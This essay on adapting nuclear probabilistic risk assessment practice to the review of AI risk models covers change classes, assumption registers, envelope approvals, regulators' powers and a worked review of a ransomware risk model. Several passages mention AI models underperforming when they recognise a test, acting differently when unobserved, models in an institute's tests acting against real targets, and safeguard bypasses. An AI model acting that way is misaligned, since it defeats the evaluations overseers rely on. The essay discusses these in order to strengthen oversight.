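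The NRC distinguishes maintenance of a PRA from an upgrade. A change counts as an upgrade if the analysts use a method that is new to that PRA, apply a familiar method in a different context, or bring in requirements of the standard that did not apply before. Any other change is maintenance. An upgrade needs a new peer review, limited to what changed, before the operator relies on it. Maintenance needs no new review because reviewers have already examined the methods and the operator has shown it can apply them.

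Whether a change counts as maintenance or an upgrade does not depend on how much it changes the risk. If the generators in the grid-failure example turned out to fail 4 percent of the time instead of 3, entering the new figure would be maintenance, even though core damage frequency would rise by about a third. Adding earthquakes to the PRA would be an upgrade even if they contributed almost nothing to the risk.

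If an upgrade uses a method that is new to the whole industry, the upgrade receives a peer review in addition to the separate review of the method.

Holders of a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, must also upgrade their PRA on a fixed schedule, every four years until the plant closes for good. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events and operating states in the standards that the NRC had endorsed a year earlier. Most American reactors have older licences and fall outside this rule. The July 2026 proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, lists no change to the four-year cycle in its summary of major provisions. A separate licensing framework for future plants, announced in NRC (2026), took effect in April, so the cycle may not apply to all new reactors.

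The July proposal would let operators change certain methods of safety analysis without asking the NRC first if they had an acceptable programme for validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal "at a high level" but warned of pitfalls in allowing more flexibility. An AI regulator could eventually give similar flexibility to developers with a good record of managing changes, but no developer has such a record yet.

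### Risk monitors

PRA upgrades can be four years apart, but many plants can recalculate their risk within minutes using a risk monitor, a version of the PRA for everyday use. Staff enter which equipment is out of service, and the software calculates the core damage frequency for that configuration. American operators must assess the risk of maintenance work before they begin it, and many use a risk monitor to do so.

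In the grid-failure example, 30 days with one broken generator added about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage. The NRC lets some operators calculate their own time limit for a repair, which is normally the time it takes the added probability to reach 10⁻⁵, up to a maximum of 30 days. Here the limit would be 18 days. If the steam-driven pump also failed, core damage frequency would rise to 1.5 × 10⁻³ per year, which would use up the whole 10⁻⁵ in two and a half days. Staff would have to recalculate the limit within 12 hours at most.

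The calculation can be this fast because the PRA already includes the generator and the pump, and reviewers have checked what happens without them, so the monitor only has to mark them as unavailable in the model.

An AI developer could build a similar tool for conditions it has already modelled, such as a filter outage. Suppose a channel receives two serious attempts at misuse a day, of which 0.1 percent succeed with the filter and 2 percent without it. (All AI numbers from here on are illustrative unless a source is named.) Each day without the filter adds 0.038 expected successes, so a limit of 0.1 would give the developer about two and a half days to repair the filter or close the channel, or less if attackers heard about the outage. But the tool could not calculate the risk from a new AI model until someone had found out how the new model differs from the old one.

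### How quickly an AI system changes

A nuclear power plant keeps the same reactor for decades, but an AI developer can change a model's tools, filters or system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request) within days and replace the model within months. New weights change the uplift, new tools create new pathways to harm, and new groups of users change the number of attempts.

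Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on August 14 but covers events only up to July 15, so its information was already a month old. Mowshowitz comments that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In September METR published a summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic waits the full six months its policy allows before the next report, the information in the August report will be seven months old by then. Anthropic also issues updates outside these periodic reports, as it did in April when it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, but a reader has to combine several documents to work out the current position.

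How large a change looks depends on the test. In the August report, an unreleased model called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index. Mowshowitz equates that to about a month of progress and suspects that it is an underestimate. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. A developer that updated its risk model only after a large rise in the general index would have missed this jump.

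Developers can also change their definitions. Anthropic has reworded its risk thresholds, and the one for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about the routes it leaves out. He also wants a much higher bar for changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it. A reviewer comparing two ratings should first check that the underlying definition did not change between them.

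*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against an assumed defence. Modellers could represent how attackers and defenders respond to each other over time, but this would add many parameters and more uncertainty. A simpler risk model that the developer updates often is probably the better choice for now, because developers already struggle to justify the parameters they have.

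### A register of assumptions

To update a risk model quickly, its maintainers need to know which numbers a piece of news affects. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured tracking the assumptions behind each parameter, together with the evidence for them and the confidence in them. A register for a cyber misuse model could contain entries like these:

| Assumption | Parameter that depends on it | Evidence and confidence | Sign that it has failed |
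|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 criminal groups are interested | Number of attackers | Police data, low | Banned accounts double in a month |
| AI raises success at the last stage to 40 percent | Uplift | Trial with an earlier model, medium | A new model scores above the range in the trial |
| Nobody can get past both filters at once | Combined failure rate | 500 hours of testing, medium | One request gets past both |
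| Every channel has working filters | Share of unfiltered traffic | Logs, high | Use of the model that no log explains |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in real use | Every failure rate from a test | Comparison with monitored use, low | More failures in use than in tests |

Each entry also needs an owner who watches for the warning sign. The workshop suggested drawing on threat intelligence, incident databases and records of how attackers use the models. Much of this information belongs to different organisations, so a developer may be unable to watch every entry alone.

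If a risk model has 40 independent assumptions and each has a 98 percent chance of staying true for three months, the chance that all 40 stay true is about 45 percent. The developer should therefore expect at least one to fail in most quarters.

The register also shows which assumptions need the closest review. Suppose one assumption has a 30 percent chance of failing and would raise the risk by half, while another has a 5 percent chance and would multiply the risk by 20. The expected increase in risk is 15 percent for the first and 95 percent for the second, so the second deserves more attention even though it is less likely to fail. Assumptions that support many parameters, such as the last one in the table, are often like the second, unlikely to fail but with a large effect on the risk if they do.

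### Triggers for an update

The workshop participants did not agree on how often developers should update their risk models, but they generally thought that important new evidence should trigger an update, not only the calendar. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives four examples of triggers: a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, new capability test results and the failure of a core assumption. A developer should add new tools and new bypasses to this list, and set a deadline for the update that each trigger requires.

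| Trigger | What the developer does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model, meaning any change to the weights | Repeats the capability and safeguard tests | Before release or internal use |
| New tool or permission | Searches for new pathways to harm | Before access begins |
| New bypass | Recalculates the risk with the bypass open | One day |
| Novel attack anywhere in the industry | Compares it with the list of scenarios | One week |
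| Failed assumption | Recalculates every parameter linked to it | One week |

The definition of a new model refers to the weights because a developer can retrain a model and keep its name. Internal use counts because some models, such as Model 2, were for internal use only.

The workshop participants pointed out that updating a risk model on fixed dates can leave it outdated when things change quickly, and waste effort on validation when little changes. But an event can trigger an update only if somebody notices it. The gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors lasted eleven months, and a purely event-based system would not have updated the risk model in that time. A scheduled check might have missed the gap too, but it would at least have given someone a reason to look.

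Suppose important changes happen at random times. If the developer updates the risk model only at a review every 26 weeks, the average delay before it includes a change is 13 weeks. If the developer notices 80 percent of changes and updates the risk model for those within two weeks, and the scheduled review finds the rest, the average delay falls to about four weeks. Without the scheduled review, the other 20 percent might never enter the risk model.

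A developer should therefore use both and also follow the nuclear rule for applications. Whenever it bases a decision on the risk model, it should list the changes the model does not yet include and show that they would not alter the decision.

### Three classes of change

Outside reviewers cannot examine every edit to a system prompt. The nuclear distinction between maintenance and upgrades is a good starting point for deciding what to examine, but it is too lenient for AI. A nuclear operator that replaces a pump can still use the industry's data on pumps, whereas a new AI model can make most of the evidence behind a risk model obsolete even if every scenario and method stays the same.

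The NRC has had to adapt its own rules for changes to a new kind of plant. In June 2026, according to the Federal Register, it endorsed an alternative procedure for plants whose licences rely more heavily on PRA, because the existing criteria might not readily apply to them. For AI, the procedure could have three classes:

| Class | When it applies | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | The scenarios and methods stay the same, the evidence still covers the system, and total risk has risen by less than 25 percent since the last outside review | A second analyst at the developer checks the change and logs it |
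| Partial review | A new tool, channel or scenario appears, a safeguard assumption fails, or the total rise reaches 25 percent | Three outside reviewers examine the affected parts for a week |
| Full review | The developer uses a new method, the AI model goes beyond the range of the evidence, or an assumption behind most of the risk model fails | A full peer review, plus a separate review of any new method |

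The 25 percent limit applies to the total so that a developer cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. Three successive increases of 8 percent would compound to 26 percent and require a partial review.

Changes that could increase risk should wait until the review is complete. A stronger filter or a fix for a bypass should be deployed immediately, with any review afterwards. The regulator could inspect a sample of the updates that the developer classed as routine. If 10 percent of them were misclassified, a random sample of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of those.

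The workload seems manageable. In a year with three full reviews of 30 person-weeks each and twelve partial reviews of three person-weeks each, a developer would need 126 person-weeks of outside review, 40 percent more than for the full reviews alone.

#### Five changes classified

| Change | Class |
|---|---|
| The developer edits the system prompt to make answers shorter | Routine update, if the safeguard test gives the same result |
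| A coding agent gets access to the internet | Partial review |
| A tester finds a way past both filters | Partial review, after an immediate recalculation |
| A new AI model solves harder tasks than any the experts considered | Full review |
| The developer replaces its human experts with simulated ones | Full review |

The developer has to repeat the safeguard test after the edit to the system prompt, even though the edit looks harmless. Suppose the filters and the model together stopped all 300 dangerous requests before the edit and stop 297 afterwards. The upper 95 percent limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent. If the risk is proportional to that rate, it has risen by far more than 25 percent, so the edit needs a partial review.

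Internet access gives the agent new ways to cause harm, so reviewers have to repeat part of the scenario search. They can keep the existing estimates for channels that don't involve the agent.

The developer can recalculate the risk from the bypass the same day by estimating how many attackers will learn it. After the developer closes the bypass, the failure rate may still be higher than the original estimate, because the discovery is evidence that other bypasses exist. The reviewers should ask for new tests before they accept the original estimate again.

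The new AI model needs a full review because the experts' estimates, the uplift trial and the safeguard tests all concern weaker models. Replacing the experts also needs a full review, even though the AI system is unchanged, because the developer has adopted a method that reviewers have not examined.

### Approving future models in advance

A full review of every new model could delay releases by weeks. A developer could avoid this by asking for an envelope assessment, in which reviewers assess a range of possible future models and set limits for them. A model that stays within every limit would then need only a short check.

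The early site permit is a precedent from nuclear regulation. It lets a company have a site approved before choosing a reactor, by specifying maximum values for characteristics such as the heat the plant releases. The company can later build any reactor within those limits, subject to the remaining reviews. The NRC also sometimes lets an operator include a planned modification in its PRA, deciding case by case. The operator must give the peer reviewers the details in advance, and their report must clearly identify the modification.

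An AI envelope might allow any model that scores no more than 70 percent on a hacking test, has no new tools and fails no more than 1 percent of safeguard tests. SaferAI's experts have already done some of the groundwork by estimating risk at several levels of capability. An envelope would also let reviewers do their work before a finished model creates pressure to approve it. And it would require the developer to consider future risks, something Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's August report.

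A model can meet every limit in the envelope and still differ in a way that nobody measured. Engineers can list most of the reactor characteristics that matter to a site and measure them directly, whereas a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of what an AI model can do. An envelope based on a general capability index might have admitted Model 2, despite its much higher score on research tasks. Developers would also have a reason to train models to score just below the limit, and a model that recognised the test might underperform without being trained to.

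These problems are serious enough to rule out envelopes for loss of control, where the evidence depends most on how a model behaves when it detects no sign of a test. For misuse, an envelope could work, but only if the regulator includes secret tasks in the check and compares the limit with the upper end of the likely range for the model's true success rate. For example, a model that scores 66 percent on a test of 200 tasks could have a true success rate of over 71 percent, so it would not fit under a limit of 70 percent.

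The approval of an AI envelope should also expire after six months at most. The NRC has proposed removing the expiry date from early site permits, which makes some sense because a site changes slowly, but AI systems change faster. Any new bypass, attack or failed assumption that affects the envelope's limits should suspend the approval until reviewers have examined the change.

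## The staff, access and powers a reviewing authority needs

A regulator can leave routine updates to a developer, or rely on a peer review, only if it can examine the case on its own when something looks wrong. The NRC can do this at every American plant, but most public bodies that might judge AI risk models cannot.

### What stands behind the NRC's lighter reviews

In 2025 the NRC had about 2,800 staff and a budget of just under $1 billion. Few of them specialise in PRA, but the regional offices have senior analysts who calculate how serious an inspection finding is.

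Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the companies the agency regulates repay nearly all of it. The owner of an operating reactor pays about $5 million a year in fees, and applicants also pay about $300 for each hour that staff spend on their requests. The fees go to the Treasury, so an operator who dislikes a decision has no direct control over the agency's income.

The NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They can go wherever employees can, and the operator is not allowed to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC generally limits inspectors to seven years at one site to keep them from growing too close to the people they watch.

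The NRC can also require an operator to answer questions in writing and under oath, to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the operator's licence. It used this power in 1988 to obtain the plant-by-plant studies. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence, so an operator must convince the NRC before it can start.

The NRC may not use these powers even when it has reason to. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The owner argued for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare the owner expense.

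### Who could review AI risk models

| Body | Staff and budget | Legal access to models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical specialists (October 2026); £80 million a year (December 2026) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily (November 2026) | None (November 2026) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | None; voluntary agreements (2025) | None (2025) |
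| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | More than 125 staff, many of whom work on other AI policy (2025) | Can demand information and evaluate models (since August 2026) | Can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no prior approval (since August 2026) |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | SB 53 created no testing body (2025) | None; the Office receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments (since January 2026) | None; the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (since January 2026) |

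The staff and powers a reviewing authority needs are split between institutions. The British institute has a large team of testers but no legal powers, while the EU AI Office has the strongest powers but has barely begun to use them.

More than 100 specialists would probably be enough for the work described so far. Five developers that each needed 126 person-weeks of outside review a year would keep about 15 people busy. Two resident examiners at each company would add ten, and a reference model and repeat tests might take another 40. These numbers are illustrative. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, has contrasted the institute's £80 million with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide. A reviewer does not have to match what developers spend on chips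 and data centres, so the task is less hopeless than that ratio of 25,000 to one suggests. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute a further £120 million in October 2026.

A reviewing authority must also be able to contain the models it tests. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the institute had stopped all relevant activity after models in its own tests took action against real targets. The institute has published an investigation and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The minister thought existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at developers, which implies that the institute, an expert public body, had not fully applied them.

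### Britain's dispute over compulsory access

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government has not introduced them (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). The institute therefore has to negotiate for access to models. In October 2026 the minister reported weeks of talks with developers and the US government to keep the institute's access before release. Gemini 4 Argon was one of the models then under test (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that this way of working has come under threat. It also encourages a subtle form of capture, because an institute that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the previous one.

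The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a committee of MPs, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several concern the powers that the NRC has and the institute lacks:

- a legal right of access to models;
- independent verification of developers' safety claims;
- controls on training and internal use;
- compulsory incident reports;
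- the power to restrict or halt deployment.

The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ. For example, if a developer's risk estimate differed tenfold from that of a reference model, the institute could explain the gap, but the developer could still release its AI model.

The committee separately calls for stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model's weights. The EU's powers are weak here too. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded, so for open weights the authority has to act before release. An authority that controls only releases would also have had no power over OpenAI's internal use of the research model that helped break into Hugging Face.

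Metreweli wants developers to give independent researchers access before every commercial release, much as aircraft and medicines are assessed first. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in December 2026. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, and Reynolds fears that a law requiring testing would leave Britain without the models it needs for its defence.

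*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research showing that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other causes must explain much of the delay. The gap of four percentage points roughly indicates how much stricter European rules might add. An increase of that size seems acceptable in exchange for a right of access, unless the withheld models are the ones that matter most for cyber defence. Britain could reduce the risk by adopting the same test as the EU, because a developer that refused would then lose a much larger market.

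The government is also seeking narrower powers. It tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further legislation and an industry consultation would follow. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. The powers could apply to a foreign developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad discretion. The amendment would help protect essential services from attacks, but it might not cover a developer's biological risk model.

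### Verification in California

California's SB 53 is based on the view that companies know most about their own systems. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting developers to design their risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say. They see it as an answer to the dilemma that legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may allow serious harm. The evidence from such a law makes the next law better. New York and Illinois have already followed its example.

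California's trust-but-verify approach is much weaker on verification than on trust. The state can penalise a false statement about catastrophic risk, but only if somebody discovers that it is false. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's statement on research acceleration, so it could see that the public wording left out doubts. An official with only a summary would have had nothing to compare it with. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The most useful addition would be a power like the NRC's to demand sworn answers, because it needs few staff and puts anyone who signs a misleading answer at legal risk.

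### Resident examiners

*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reviews ideas circulating before the American midterm elections, including a proposal to give independent evaluators access to developers' internal models and safety procedures as well as their released products. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, supports this proposal. Anthropic has compared the METR staff it hosts to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government and do not need the bank's consent.

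A public examiner at an AI developer could check every week whether the filters cover each channel, read monitoring logs, and see a new model before the company starts using it internally. That would suit AI better than a visit every few months. The gap in filtering on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted eleven months, and an examiner with access to the logs might have asked why one group of users had no filters.

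In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, examined for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. He found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks, and one person described seeing this happen within three weeks of starting work. A seven-year limit would not prevent that. An AI authority could move examiners every year, send them in pairs, and have colleagues who have never worked at the company read their notes. Examiners who move often would know less about the company's systems, but those systems change so fast that much of this knowledge would soon be out of date anyway.

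### Making up for thin expertise

Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies pay, so agencies can recruit some. An authority that still had too few experts could borrow expertise in several ways, each of which carries a different risk of regulatory capture.

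#### Seconded staff

Developers, universities and evaluation groups could lend the authority specialists for a year or two. These specialists know current practice, which permanent officials may not. But those who expect to return to a developer, or hope to be hired by one, may avoid offending it.

Conflicts of interest are an everyday problem in a field this small. Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. In Britain, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a committee chair to the AI minister, raised a possible conflict of interest over a role at Anthropic for the chair of ARIA, a public research agency. These cases don't show that anyone acted improperly, but they do mean that secondees need the same conflict-of-interest rules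 as peer reviewers, plus a waiting period before they join a company they have reviewed.

#### Licensed private reviewers

A regulator could license firms to do the detailed work, then check a sample of it itself. Lorica warns against copying credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave high grades to many bad ones. Lorica prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long tested how products fail.

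Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, so who pays cannot fully explain the difference. It is easier to see whether a toaster catches fire than whether a mortgage security will default in five years, and a tester that passes bad toasters soon loses its reputation. AI risk models are closer to mortgage securities in this respect. The authority would therefore have to assign the reviewing firms, pay them from a common fund, and employ enough experts of its own to notice when a firm is too lenient.

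#### National laboratories

Idaho National Laboratory gives the NRC continuity and skills that the agency would find hard to maintain alone. Government laboratories could do the same for an authority reviewing AI developers, particularly on biological and nuclear weapons, where they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

Reviewing authorities can come to depend on developers for equipment. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If they provide all of it, two-thirds of the support will come from companies whose models the laboratory might have to judge. The resources may help research on defences, but the laboratory should not also assess those companies' biological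 risk estimates unless it could operate without their help.

#### AI-assisted review

AI could search a long risk report for missing sources, inconsistent numbers and assumptions that have changed since the last version. British government departments have tried something similar with code. A minister told Parliament in October that AI had helped find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories during two pilot programmes. An engineer can confirm that kind of result.

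Judging whether an argument is sound is harder to delegate. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object to proposals to write nuclear licensing documents with language models. They argue that the purpose of licensing is for people to reason about and understand a plant's safety, and that generated text does not serve this purpose. They also warn that a tiny mistake can have serious consequences and that commercial models are not secure enough for sensitive nuclear data.

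Their argument is strongest against an authority that lets AI write its verdict, and weaker against one that uses AI to find passages for a person to check. Even in the second case, the authority would be relying on a product of the industry it regulates. If a developer wrote its report with the same model, the authority could miss the same errors the developer missed. The authority should run models from at least two other developers on its own computers, and test them by planting errors and counting how many they find. If a model found 18 of 20, the authority could place some trust in its results, but only for the kinds of error that were planted.

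### Political pressure on the NRC

A regulator can have experts, money and legal powers and still lose its independence. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. According to the order, only two of the reactors the agency had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order attributes this to slow reviews, hourly fees that reward delay, and radiation rules that treat even the smallest dose as harmful. The government wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, partly for national security and to power industries such as AI.

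The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and caps the fees it can recover. It also tells the agency to reconsider its radiation model and to cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. In 2000, that committee warned against accepting a PRA simply because it met the standard.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is weakening both the rules and the regulator's independence, and justifying this with a supposed AI arms race. They object that nobody has offered a tested replacement for the radiation standards. They also point out that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they plan to buy power from, which could put commercial deadlines ahead of safety. They expect politics to distort the weighing of costs and benefits until the public has to accept more risk.

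The government has a point about incentives, because an agency that charges by the hour and gets blamed for accidents, but not for plants that never open, has little reason to hurry. Its figure of two reactors is less convincing. The NRC licensed 14 new reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished only two. Cost and weak demand stopped most of the others.

The concern about independence holds whoever is right about radiation. In June 2025 the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause and broke the law. Regardless of the statute, a commissioner who can lose the job over a disagreement will find it harder to refuse a licence.

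An AI authority would face this pressure from its first day, because governments see AI as vital to their economies and security. A flat annual levy would avoid the complaint about hourly fees. Deadlines are reasonable if the law states that a missed deadline does not count as approval. The law could also require the authority to publish its technical staff's recommendation before its leaders decide, as far as secrecy allows, so that ministers who overruled the experts would have to do so publicly.

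## A worked review of one cyber misuse model

Even a regulator with enough staff and legal power has to work through a developer's calculation and reach a decision. This section follows that process for one risk model, starting with the developer's claim. The scenario comes from SaferAI's cyber study, but any number without a cited source is illustrative.

### The developer's claim

In the scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into the network of a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom to unlock them and keep the copies secret. Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI, 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 6.4 percent of the time, and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to $102 million a year. The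 example keeps this structure but uses rounder numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI, according to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 54 |
| Damage per year | $30 million | $81 million |

The developer wants to release a new AI model to its customers. The regulator has set a limit of $100 million a year for this scenario. It defined the scenario itself so that developers cannot get under the limit by splitting one kind of attack into several. The developer claims that its total is below the limit.

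### Stating the decision

The reviewer first writes down exactly what the risk model must show, which is that the expected damage from these attacks in the year after release will be below $100 million, including attacks that would have happened without AI. If the developer could subtract those attacks, it would report only $51 million. An attack counts as successful once the group has copied and encrypted the data, whether or not the company pays. "Expected" means the average over possible outcomes, so a single year with $120 million of damage would not prove the claim wrong.

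Aviation has a limit this specific. Murray and colleagues point out that the US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours.

The developer's estimate leaves little room for error. It assumes a success rate of 3 percent, and any rate above 3.7 percent would put the total over the limit.

### Checking the boundary

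The developer summarizes the result as covering "ransomware attacks on small companies", but the risk model covers only some of them. Murray and colleagues' estimates show how narrow such a scenario is. Of about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers, they estimate that about 200 are groups of around ten people, 80 of those groups attack companies of this size, 32 of the 80 both copy and encrypt data, and 10 of the 32 get in through a software flaw. In a survey they cite, software flaws accounted for 29 percent of ransomware incidents at companies with 100 to 250 employees, and stolen login details for 30 percent.

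Like Murray and colleagues, the developer assumes that every group can use the AI model's full hacking ability, as if there were no safeguards. This cautious assumption means that a gap in one channel's filters could not make the total too low. Attacks that the developer's own AI agents might carry out during testing are outside the boundary and need a separate risk model.

### Grading three requirements

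A claim that risk is below a threshold needs Grade 3 on each of the sample requirements for an AI standard.

| Requirement | What the reviewer found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario search | Two searches by one team; the omitted variants add at most 4 percent to the risk | 2 |
| Elicitation quality | Five specialists, two of them from outside, gave ranges and reasons, but the question did not define an "attempt" | Below 1 |
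| Safeguard effectiveness | Complete logs; the safeguards stopped all 300 test requests, but nobody attacked them freely | 1 |

The low grade for safeguards does not affect the claim, because the calculation does not rely on them. The other two shortfalls would entitle the regulator to return the application, but it continues the review because the developer intends to resubmit and should know everything that is wrong.

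None of the three requirements covers how the developer combined the steps of the attack, so a reviewer who stopped at the grades would miss the largest error. Under NEI's procedure for new reactors, reviewers examine the model broadly and look more deeply at parts of it, depending on what they find. Here the small margin is a good reason to look more closely at the success rate.

The developer's 3 percent comes from exercises on 200 simulated company networks, in which testers used the AI model to attempt four steps. When the testers failed at a step, the organisers gave them the access they needed to try the next one, so every step has 200 results. The developer then multiplied the success rates for the four steps.

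| Step | Success on all 200 networks | Success where every earlier step had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Gain administrator rights | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Spread through the network | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Copy and encrypt the data | 100 of 200 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All four steps | 3% (product of the averages) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

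A network with weak defences at one step tends to have weak defences at the next, so attackers who get in have a better than average chance of getting further. Three of the rates rise by only ten percentage points each, but together these increases double the result. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has succeeded.

### Writing the findings

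A useful finding has four parts: the observation (what the reviewers saw), the basis (why it is a defect), the consequence (its effect on the total or the decision), and the resolution (what would close the finding).

An example from nuclear regulation shows why the consequence needs a number where possible. *Seismic PRA Peer Review Findings* (Fong and Pfefferkorn, 2016) collects lightly edited examples for the NRC. In one, reviewers objected to old failure data. The operator replied that "minor changes" to failure rates would have a "negligible impact" but defined neither term, so NRC staff could not tell whether the problem mattered.

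#### Finding: the developer treated the attack steps as independent

- Observation: The developer multiplied four average success rates to get 3 percent. Its own records show 12 complete successes in 200 exercises, or 6 percent.
- Basis: Multiplying the averages is correct only if success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. The records show that it does.
- Consequence: The expected number of successful attacks rises from 54 to 108 a year and the damage from $81 million to $162 million, so the claim fails.
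- Resolution needed: Use the success rate for complete attacks, recalculate the total and its range, and check every other risk model built the same way.

The 2 percent baseline needs no correction, because the developer took it from records of complete attacks. The correction therefore doubles only the figure with AI, which raises the multiple by which AI increases the damage from the developer's estimate of 2.7 to 5.4. If the baseline had contained the same error, both figures would have doubled and the multiple would have stayed at 2.7.

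#### Finding: the experts' question did not define an attempt

- Observation: The developer asked how many attempts a group makes each year. The experts answered five without AI and six with it.
- Basis: The elicitation requirement calls for an exact definition and units. At five attempts and a 2 percent success rate, a group would succeed once in ten years, which is hardly a living.
- Consequence: Some experts may have counted campaigns against many companies as single attempts. The damage could then be several times higher, but nobody can calculate a corrected figure yet.
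- Resolution needed: Ask again, defining an attempt as an attack on one company's network. Then compare the 20 successes a year in the baseline with police and insurance records.

The number of ransomware attempts depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues found a count of 493 million in 2022, or about 160,000 for each person they believe works in ransomware. They suspect that such counts include every phishing email or scan. Their own estimate of 200 attempts per group is based partly on how many attacks ten people could manage and how often those people would need a ransom to stay motivated.

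#### Finding: the claim is wider than the risk model

- Observation: The summary refers to ransomware attacks on small companies in general. The calculation covers only groups that enter through a software flaw and both copy and encrypt data.
- Basis: Attackers also use other routes, such as stolen login details, which the developer has not modelled.
- Consequence: The total stays the same, but a reader could wrongly use it to judge the risk from those routes.
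- Resolution needed: Name the route in the claim, and state that the result cannot support decisions about other kinds of ransomware attack.

### Which input matters most

The reviewer next changes one input at a time, starting from the corrected total of $162 million.

| Input | Corrected value | Plausible range | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 300 | 250 to 400 | $135 million to $216 million |
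| Attempts per group | 6 | 4 to 12 | $108 million to $324 million |
| Success rate | 6% | 3% to 10% | $81 million to $270 million |
| Damage per success | $1.5 million | $1 million to $2.5 million | $108 million to $270 million |

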